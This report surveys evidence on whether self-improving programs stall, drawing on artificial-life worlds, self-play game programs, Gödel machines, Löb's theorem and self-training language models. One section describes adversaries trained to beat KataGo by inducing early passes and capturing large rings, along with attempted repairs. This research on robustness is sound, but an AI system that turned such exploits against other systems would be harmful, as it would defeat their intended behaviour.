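In his longest runs, Ray gave programs of different lengths an equal chance. Lengths stayed around 80 instructions while hundreds of millions were executed, then jumped to between 400 and 800. The dominant lengths kept changing within that range, but Ray saw no population settle outside it. Two populations died out after moving towards longer programs, probably because each copy now contained too many errors. Evolution already seemed to have stalled in these runs, although the variety of parasites in Tierra helps explain why Ray called its evolution open-ended.

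### Avida: complex functions need simpler steps

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a similar world called Avida to test how evolution produces complexity. The ancestral organism had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Its descendants received extra processor time if they computed any of nine logical functions. The simplest doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they match, which takes at least five basic logical operations in the right order.

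The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more genomes, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of length 50. But no particular simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes that left one or two of them unrewarded.

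Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful line back to the ancestor. The first organism that could perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had more than halved the organism's fitness. When the researchers reversed this mutation, EQU disappeared, so an evaluator that discarded every harmful change would have removed a step this line needed to reach EQU.

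The researchers rewarded useful intermediate steps, which could be seen as rigging the experiment. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, which is a good answer for biology. But the need for these steps is a difficulty for self-improving programs, because in this experiment people designed them. The lineage they traced could perform all nine functions by the 306th of its 344 genetic changes, and after that there were no new functions left to reward.

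### Measuring whether innovation continues

A simulation can keep changing without producing anything useful, so researchers needed a way to tell the two apart. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, gave each distinct genome a counter that goes up by one for every time step it survives. Adding up the counters gives the total activity, and dividing this by the number of kinds, *D*, gives the mean:

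mean activity = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*_D) / *D*

If three kinds have survived for 10, 20 and 60 steps, the total is 90 and the mean is 30. A separate statistic tracks new kinds whose counters have risen high enough to suggest that they are useful.

Useless kinds can also survive by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. The shadow had the same mutation rate, and its births and deaths happened at the same moments, but it chose at random which creature reproduced or died. They counted only activity above the shadow's level as adaptation. In the most open-ended of their three classes, useful new kinds keep arriving and the number of kinds keeps growing.

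They applied the measure to Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, and to two collections of fossils, the larger covering 7,111 families. The fossil record fell into the open-ended class despite its mass extinctions, but Echo did not at any setting they tried. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) had already found the same contrast between fossils and two other simulations. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra also failed to reach the open-ended class.

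The comparison has weaknesses. Fossils have no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family common enough to leave fossils was well adapted. More fossils are also available from recent periods than from older ones, which exaggerates the growth in the number of families. The comparison also depends on the measure chosen. *Models of Extinction* notes that species lifetimes in Tierra follow roughly the same statistical pattern as those in the fossil record. Some later artificial systems did pass the test for unbounded activity, but they included deliberately simple models that their makers found underwhelming, so passing it is not enough to show open-ended evolution in any interesting sense.

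### Why the innovations ran out

The best-supported explanation is that the simulated worlds were too simple. In Bugs, one of the 1997 simulations, creatures gathered food on blocks of nine squares. Up to about 10³² genomes were possible, but the best any strategy could do was visit all nine squares. In Evita, the other simulation, all that mattered was how fast a program copied itself. Experiments in Avida support this explanation, since changing only the rewards reduced the number of successes from 23 to none. Organisms can make their world richer by becoming part of one another's environment, as Tierra's parasites did, but this was not enough to keep Tierra's evolution going indefinitely.

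Ray also thought that Tierra's instruction set was not very powerful. It had only 32 instructions, although such sets can in principle express any computation. A fixed set cannot be the whole explanation, because life has used nearly the same genetic code, with 64 codons and about 20 amino acids, for billions of years. The effects of small changes to a program matter more. In ordinary machine code, almost any mutation breaks the program, and Ray had designed Tierra's language to avoid this.

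Systems can also extend their own language. Cao and Yang describe DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring pieces of its solutions into reusable functions and uses them on later tasks. People still supply its tasks and evaluator. Cao and Yang add that a new concept may be useful only for tasks the system can't yet express, so a fixed evaluator may reject it too early.

A lack of computing power is harder to rule out. Koza's results improved with faster machines, and at the speed Ray gives for his larger computers, his longest run would have taken only about two days. But more searching did not help the Avida populations that lacked intermediate rewards. Langdon was inspired by Lenski's experiment with bacteria, which were still acquiring beneficial mutations after 60,000 generations. His programs evolved for more generations than that and mostly gained useless code, so the number of generations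 alone doesn't explain the difference. But the bacteria had much larger populations and a genome of 4.6 million base pairs in which mutations could occur.

### What biological evolution proves

Life has produced new families of organisms for more than 500 million years, with no designer and no fixed score to maximize. This is strong evidence against the claim that every process of variation and selection must soon stall. But we can't use it to estimate how much computing a program would need to do the same, because nobody knows how much of the Earth's size, chemistry and history was necessary.

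A growing number of families is also different from recursive self-improvement, because evolution can keep producing new ways to survive without getting better at any task people care about. Tierra's parasites were real innovations, but they had become good only at using their neighbours' code.

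## Self-play in games: a loop that did keep improving

Tierra's programs competed with one another, but nobody scored them. Programs that learn board games can also compete against copies of themselves, and the rules of the game determine who wins. Some started by making random moves and became stronger than any human player. So there must be a more specific reason why other projects stalled than that machines can't improve themselves.

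### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and by 1955 had a version that learned. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces and how freely the pieces could move.

A score that takes the next few moves into account is usually more accurate than one based on the current position alone, and Samuel used the difference between the two to teach the program. If a position scores +2 at first but −3 after the program looks ahead, the program gives less weight to the features that made the position look good.

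For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta's stayed fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, so Alpha's next opponent was harder to beat. Samuel took three losses as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track, so the program then set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

Samuel's checkers program could not change the value it gave to having more pieces than the opponent. Samuel set this value himself, because a program that valued having fewer pieces would get better at losing them. Without a fixed value, the program might also have settled on features that were easy to predict but useless, such as the number of squares on the board. Lenat later did something similar when he prevented EURISKO's rules from changing part of the program.

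Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than he did in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. After 28 games of one test series, people described it as a "better-than-average player". But Samuel thought the tests had reached diminishing returns, and in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) he blamed the plateau on the program's features, which it could only select from a list that people had chosen.

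In the second paper, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with tables that could record how features worked in combination. He trained both methods on moves from published games and measured how well their rankings of moves matched the recommended ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The new method did better but still levelled off, at 0.48 after about 175,000 moves, compared with 0.26 after about 50,000 for the old one. In 1965, a version using the old method lost all four of its postal games against the world champion and drew one hurried game in person. Samuel wrote that getting the program to generate its own features seemed as far off as it had in 1959.

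### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro made progress on this problem by replacing the list of features with a small neural network. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described how the network learned backgammon by playing both sides. It estimated the likely result from each position. After every move, training shifted the network's earlier estimates towards its new one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result.

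In the first experiments, the network received as input only the number of pieces at each location. It played its first games so badly that they could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, a program that Tesauro had trained on games between experts. Some of its weights had formed patterns that resembled features a person might have designed. Samuel's program could not produce such features.

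To do better than Neurogammon, though, Tesauro had to add the features he had designed by hand for that program. With these features, the first version of TD-Gammon lost to top human players by an average of about a quarter of a point per game over 51 games. A later version lost a 40-game session against a former world champion by a single point. That version had also trained more and searched further ahead, so these results don't isolate the effect of self-play. TD-Gammon's analysis still persuaded experts to abandon an opening move they had favoured for 30 years.

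Tesauro thought the dice had helped by forcing the program into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program playing itself might see only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that looked sound in them. Researchers had already seen self-play fail this way in checkers and Go. Tesauro expected that learning such games would require some artificial source of variety.

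### How AlphaZero trains itself

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind built it from fairly standard pieces. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of games, but in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave its successor, AlphaZero, only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

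AlphaZero's neural network takes a position *s* and produces two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*_θ(*s*)

Here **p** gives a probability for each possible move, *v* is the expected result, and *θ* is the network's weights, which are random at the start. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program searches ahead from the current position. It mostly explores moves that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions, but it also tries moves it has neglected.
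2. It counts how often the search tried each move. These counts give a new set of probabilities, **π**, which are usually better than **p** because they take account of what happens later.
3. It chooses moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends. The rules then determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the network so that *v* comes closer to *z*, and **p** comes closer to **π**.
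5. It uses the adjusted network to guide the next searches.

The adjustment in step 4 reduces a single measure of error:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those produced by the search. The last term discourages large weights.

For example, the network might give one move a probability of 60% and another 10%. The search finds that the first loses a piece four moves later, so it spends most of its time on the second and raises that move's probability to 80%. After enough training on similar positions, the network gives the second move the higher probability before any search. The next search can then look beyond that move. The program also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities during training, which supplies some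 of the variety that backgammon gets from dice.

| Game | Time to overtake a leading program | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero, a later version |

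These times are short because AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to train the network. One chip would have needed more than two years to play the games from the first four hours of chess training. The finished program, however, searched much more selectively than Stockfish, examining about 80,000 chess positions a second compared with 70 million.

### What made self-play work

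The rules of a game determine who won, and they stay the same throughout training. AlphaZero's own estimates are often wrong, especially at first, but every finished game corrects them with a result that doesn't depend on the network's judgment. NELL had no such correction, so its errors could spread. Self-play between language models often has the same problem, because no rule determines which answer is better.

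An exact evaluator was not enough by itself. EURISKO also had exact rules for its space battles, but the battles were so slow to simulate that it had time for 39,000 at most. Board games are much faster to simulate, so a program can practise far more. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, or almost 2.9 billion positions in total, counting any repeats. Tesauro warned that this advantage might not carry over to subjects such as finance, where a program may have only a fixed amount of historical data.

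Self-play also supplies opponents of suitable difficulty. A beginner that plays only against a champion loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. Against an equal, it wins about half the time, and the opponent improves as it does. In Avida, the hardest function never evolved unless researchers also rewarded simpler ones, whereas nobody has to design such intermediate steps for AlphaZero.

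Self-play can also work in games with hidden information, such as Stratego, where players can't see the identity of enemy pieces. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos learned the game by playing 163 million games against itself. It beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws. Its designers had added a second network to guess what the hidden pieces were.

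Mathematics has a similarly exact evaluator in proof checkers, programs such as Lean that verify each step of a formal proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned to write Lean proofs with a method modelled on AlphaZero. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. But a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, which AM's heuristics were meant to estimate. And unlike an improving opponent, it doesn't provide gradually harder problems.

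### Where the improvement stops

AlphaZero's training is recursive in one respect, because a better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate. Training does not change the rest of the method, which people wrote.

People have continued to improve the method themselves. KataGo, a free Go program that trains in much the same way, learns far more efficiently than earlier open versions of AlphaZero because its developers redesigned the network and the training. In July 2026 they released KataGo's first official version to support transformer networks, a design that did not come from self-play. They described these networks as stronger and more efficient than all KataGo's earlier models.

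The gains also stay within one game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general method could also play very well. The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with shogi.

Progress eventually levels off, sometimes partly because of the game itself. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, which would limit how often even a perfect program could beat a good one. But AlphaZero can also stall when there is still room to improve. Kong, Ram and Yu, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested it on Connect Four and Chomp, where they could compare its moves with perfect play. It became strong at both games but did not learn to play either perfectly. Adding correct moves from a solver to its training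 helped considerably, and produced perfect play in full games on one size of Chomp board, so the ordinary version had stopped short of what the network could learn.

### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how close KataGo had come to this. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat that one opponent rather than to play well in general.

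Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until one move before the capture.

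This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which the researchers estimated KataGo was much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet it lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

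KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this repair and two others, training new adversaries against each. The following results are for programs using 65,536 search steps per move:

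| Repair | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| A transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network | 78% |

The repairs made some attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the program nearly always beat the earlier adversaries when it searched enough. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Blocking a known attack took little effort, but the program didn't learn the general lesson about rings, which people can easily teach a novice.

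Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. If both copies of a program wrongly rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the game that would correct the mistake may never take place. Tesauro described a similar problem in 1995. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, but somebody has to find them. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

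## What mathematical theory permits and forbids

An experiment can show that one system stalled, but only a mathematical argument could show that every possible system must stall. Several such arguments have been proposed.

Physics sets an uncontroversial limit on how much any computer can calculate, as Yampolskiy points out, because signals can't travel faster than light and the supply of matter is finite. Endless improvement is therefore impossible. But this limit is far too high to explain why AM stopped where it did, so the important question is whether theory sets a much lower one.

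### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its designers supply an ordinary problem-solving program, a way of scoring success (usually the total reward expected over the machine's remaining life) and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, how the environment may respond, and the score. The machine then works as follows:

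1. The problem solver gets on with its tasks.
2. Alongside it, a proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by valid steps, so they can't produce an invalid one.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would give a higher expected score than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
4. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite. This may replace the problem solver, the searcher, or even the score, though a new score has to be better by the standard of the old one.

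Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite a Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal" in a particular sense. If the machine's searcher proves that rewrite A is better than carrying on as before, then A must also be better than waiting for rewrite B or C, because carrying on includes the chance of finding B or C later and switching to it. The machine takes account of how each rewrite affects later ones, whereas a program that accepts any immediate gain can get stuck at a local optimum.

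The theorem is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. It compares adopting a rewrite now with waiting for the machine's own proof searcher to find another, not with the best program anyone could write. The proofs also guarantee nothing unless the axioms are consistent and true of the world. Most importantly, the theorem covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful, so a Gödel machine that never finds such a proof satisfies the theorem without ever improving. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may even delete its own proof searcher, ending the process, if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever.

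### Why nobody has built a useful one

The search takes too long. The original searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer ones less. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, it gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber proved that the search is as fast as the best proof-writing program apart from a constant factor, but in this example the factor is 10²⁰. The machine may replace the searcher with a faster one, but the original searcher must first find a proof that justifies the replacement. Yampolskiy considers this kind of search infeasible in practice.

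Programs such as AlphaProof have since made proofs much easier to find, and a builder could start with one of them instead. Giving the machine something it can prove is harder. A sorting program can prove that a new routine puts every list in order in fewer steps, because that is a fact about code. To prove that people will prefer a new style of conversation, a machine would need axioms about how people respond. Schmidhuber answers that the axioms can include probabilities, and that researchers often prove things about uncertain environments. That is true, but such a proof is only as good as the probabilities it assumes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that AI's recent successes came from a shift from logic to statistical learning.

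A Gödel machine also has to miss some real improvements because it can't prove they are useful. Kurt Gödel, for whom the machine is named, showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber was not worried, arguing that humans can't do much about changes that nobody can prove useful either. But people constantly adopt changes without proof, after trying them and seeing the results.

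Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to build a Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he regarded letting a program inspect and change itself while running as a solved technical problem. On an ordinary desktop computer, his system had about 50 million opportunities a second to do so. He was still working on how to describe the system's operation within a program that the system was running. The machine would then have to prove things about code that was running during the proof and included the prover. Steunebrink doubted that anyone could start such a machine and wait for results. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting self-improving systems, as they do with children.

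A 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues, of whom Schmidhuber is one, calls the Gödel machine the "theoretical ceiling" of self-improvement.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Steunebrink also mentioned a possible obstacle that faster searching would not remove, which affects an agent that acts only on proof and tries to create a successor that does the same. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. Another component, which is not fully trusted, suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only with a valid proof that the expected result is at least as good as the default.

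If the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design, the agent may not be able to predict everything the successor will do. It therefore needs a general argument that the successor will do at least as well as its default, because the successor will depart from that default only when it has a proof, and whatever it proves will be true. The last claim causes the trouble, because if the successor uses the same axioms and rules, which we can call T, the agent has to prove in T that whatever T proves is true.

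The mathematician M. H. Löb showed in 1955 why this doesn't work. Let φ be any statement, such as "the successor's next action is safe", and suppose that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true". T can then prove φ itself:

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then φ is true".
2. Suppose T proves S. T can also check that proof, so it proves "T proves S". Putting the two together gives a proof of φ. So if T proves S, T proves φ.
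3. By our assumption, if T proves φ, then φ is true. So if T proves S, then φ is true.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is S. T can carry out all of this reasoning, so T has now proved S.
5. It follows from steps 3 and 4 that φ is true, and T has proved it.

The argument holds whether or not the action is safe. If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then T could prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent T can therefore prove this only for statements it can already prove, a point that *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) also makes. The agent can still prove particular facts about its successor, such as that a new sorting routine always works, but it can't endorse in advance whatever the successor may later prove.

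This restriction has an advantage, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again. If it trusts its future reasoning, it can argue that next time it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting does no harm. It repeats this argument every time and never presses the button. An agent that uses standard mathematics can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button.

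### Ways around the problem

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to give an agent stronger axioms than its successor. T₁ consists of T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't approve any more in this way.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a better arrangement, an endless sequence of theories in which an agent using one theory can trust the next, but only about certain claims. This lets the agent approve any number of rewrites. A claim qualifies if the agent could check it moment by moment, as with "the AI never destroys the world". "The button will eventually be pressed" does not qualify, because no finite period of waiting could show it to be false.

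Other proposals restrict the successor or change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) introduces two logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's argument fails.

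*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, led to a dispute over whether an agent could keep its trust in a logic separate from the logic itself. One objection was that the logic and the trust together form a larger system, which can't prove its own soundness. The reply was that the successor's proofs use only the original logic, so the agent doesn't need to trust the larger system. This answer works for one generation, but a successor that has to approve its own successor will need the larger system too.

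Löb's theorem concerns proof, so reasoning with probabilities may avoid it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with this observation. It sketches proofs that certain agents that choose actions by expected benefit would see no advantage in modifying themselves. One proof assumes that success depends only on what an agent does, not on how it thinks, and that its separate decisions already fit together well. Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable" to assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they look for something more realistic. Their results also concern whether an agent keeps its properties, not whether it gains abilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed to avoid Löb's theorem had the procrastination problem in almost the same form.

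Gödel machines also face this problem. Fallenstein and Soares argue that such a machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same axioms. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than no rewrite, because without one it would keep its current axioms, which it can't prove consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and might by luck use such a proof to justify the best possible action. Schmidhuber had thought that some rewrites would be easy to justify, such as one that doubled the speed of part of the searcher. Fallenstein and Soares studied a simplified version of his machine, but their argument suggests that even this rewrite may be harder to justify than he thought.

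### Inductive bias and "no free lunch"

Any set of observations fits many explanations, so a learner has to prefer some to others before it sees the evidence. This preference is its inductive bias. A strong bias helps a learner learn quickly on problems that suit the bias, but makes it learn poorly on others. According to Hall, critics argue that any learner fast enough to be useful must therefore be limited in what it can learn, and so cannot improve itself without limit.

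In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a related result, the "no free lunch" theorems. In a small example, a learner sees the answers to two yes-or-no questions and has to guess the answer to a third. The three questions have eight possible sets of answers. For each set in which the guess is right, there is another with the same first two answers in which it is wrong. Averaged over all eight, every learner therefore scores 50%, including one that rewrites itself.

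The no-free-lunch theorems imply that if every possible problem counted equally, no change to a learner could improve its average performance. But real problems are not evenly distributed, and Schmidhuber accordingly replies that the theorems cover only the special case of problems drawn uniformly at random from a finite set.

There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible black-and-white pictures made of 32 by 32 dots, and nearly all look like static on an old television. Fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ of them can have a description shorter than 900 bits, so the chance of picking one of these at random is less than one in 2¹²⁴. Yet pictures of faces and streets usually have short descriptions, because neighbouring dots tend to match. A learner biased towards such matches will do better on these pictures than one without that bias.

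The argument shows that a self-improving system can't start without assumptions. The bias it acquires from experience may also suit only tasks like those it has seen, as happened with the learned optimizer VeLO. Hall replies that individuals often have the wrong bias, but a scientific community can try many and eventually find one that fits some part of reality. Choosing among biases also requires an assumption, though perhaps a weak one, such as that methods that have worked will tend to keep working.

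### Solomonoff induction: complete but impossible to compute

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff developed a theory of prediction that assumes very little about the world. To predict how a string of symbols *x* continues, it considers every program whose output begins with *x*, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length:

*M*(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

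The probability that the next symbol is 1 is then *M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*), where *x*1 is the string *x* followed by a 1. Suppose the string so far is 010101. A 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever would have 32 times the weight of a 15-bit program that prints 010101 and then only 1s.

Hall points out that this method is provably complete, meaning it can find any regularity in the data. But no computer can carry it out exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually produce *x* and which will run forever without doing so.

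Hall adds that the method can be complete only because it is uncomputable. Suppose a program could learn to predict every regular sequence. Someone could then write another program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence follows a simple rule, yet the predictor gets every symbol wrong. Every learner that a computer can run therefore fails on some regular sequence. A different learner may predict that sequence easily and fail on another, so these failures do not set a fixed limit for all learners.

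Hall finds this encouraging. He sees no barrier to ever closer approximations of Solomonoff's ideal, so he argues that no theorem can limit learning machines to some fixed level. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have such a theorem, but it doesn't show that self-improvement would produce those closer approximations. A program could approximate the ideal without changing itself, by running more candidate programs for longer.

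The approximations also require enormous amounts of computation. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action in a model called AIXI, then designed a version with limits on time and program length. According to Schmidhuber, this version may have to run 2ˡ programs every time it acts, where *l* is the maximum program length in bits. If the maximum is only 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ programs.

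### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

In the late 1940s John von Neumann wondered how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Machines generally make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are, and evolution has produced more complex organisms. He concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only simpler machines, but that above this minimum they can build equally complex or more complex ones, and the process "can become explosive".

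Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine combines a builder with a description of that builder. The machine follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the description without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine copies the description directly, the description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever. If the description changes, later generations inherit the change.

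This showed that a machine does not have to be more complex than what it makes. But von Neumann did not say exactly where the threshold lies, and he defined complication only loosely, as "the potentiality to do things". The ability to reproduce is also not enough for lasting improvement. Tierra's programs could copy themselves, but their evolution seems to have stalled.

#### A proposed threshold for language models

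*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) proposes a similar threshold for language models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system can sustain recursive self-improvement on its own only if it can obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of the part it is improving, an ability they call introspection. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that programs can work with their own source code, and they use it to construct a program that simulates itself. They judge that current language models can partly monitor themselves but have not shown this kind of complete access.

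This is a hypothesis about language models, not a theorem. Zhang and colleagues have no single measure of a model's complexity, and they acknowledge that their conclusion about current models does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

The analogy with von Neumann's machines is also loose. His problem was how to build a new machine without losing complexity, but any computer with enough storage can copy a language model exactly. To improve itself, a model must identify which changes would help, and a complete self-description may not show which ones would. EURISKO could read and edit its own control procedure, but those edits always caused bugs. Organisms evolved greater complexity without knowing anything about their genes. Self-description is therefore not sufficient for improvement, and improvement by trial doesn't require it. However, Zhang and colleagues claim only that it may be necessary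 for complete, autonomous self-improvement.

Their own review of current systems also identifies unreliable self-evaluation as the main bottleneck. Access to a full self-description might make self-evaluation more reliable, but nobody has shown this. Researchers could test the idea by giving otherwise identical systems different amounts of information about their own workings and comparing where they stall.

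### Improvement without proof

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether any given change to a program is an improvement. Rice's theorem of 1953 similarly shows that no procedure can decide, for all programs, any nontrivial question about what they compute. But a real system has a limited lifetime and doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can often judge a particular change by proof or by testing it.

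None of these theorems prevents a system from improving by trying changes, measuring the results and keeping what works, though there is no guarantee that it always will. The results of Gödel, Löb and Rice limit what a system can guarantee about its changes in advance. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method outperforms another when performance is averaged evenly over all problems, and the argument from Solomonoff induction shows that no computer can run a perfect learner.

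Before he designed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had worked on the "success-story algorithm", which managed programs that could change the way they changed themselves. It periodically undid changes that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. These programs solved a task with far more possible states than most in the research literature. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory because the older method could only measure the effects of past changes. More recent systems have nevertheless gone back to measurement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that uses testing instead of proof.

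Without proof, mistakes can accumulate. If each change that passes a test has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that 100 such changes are all harmless is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. More careful testing reduces the risk, and undoing bad changes limits the damage, but both depend on an evaluator that measures the right thing.

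## Language models trained on their own output

A language model is a neural network that has learned, mostly from text written by people, to predict the next word. It writes by predicting one word after another, and researchers can train it on what it writes. This allows a simple self-improvement loop in which the model writes many answers, something selects the good ones, and researchers train the model on those before it writes the next batch.

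The selector is the evaluator in this loop. It can be a list of known correct answers, an outside checker such as a computer that runs the model's code, or the model's own judgment. Answer lists are reliable, but people have to write them. The model can easily judge as many answers as needed, but its judgment may share the mistakes in those answers.

### STaR: selecting by known answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to learn to reason step by step without thousands of worked solutions to copy. They started with GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with the correct answers, and only ten written examples of reasoning. The loop had four steps:

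1. The model writes some reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model succeeds, the program keeps this reasoning too, but removes the hint.
4. The researchers train the original model on everything the program kept, and the new version starts again at step 1.

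Step 3 was meant to prevent a stall. A model that learns only from questions it already answers correctly gets no information from the ones it misses, so it stops improving once it can't solve any new ones.

Before this training, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the test questions correctly. The loop raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. Training GPT-J on the answers alone, with no reasoning, gave 60.0%, and a model about 30 times larger trained the same way scored 73.0%.

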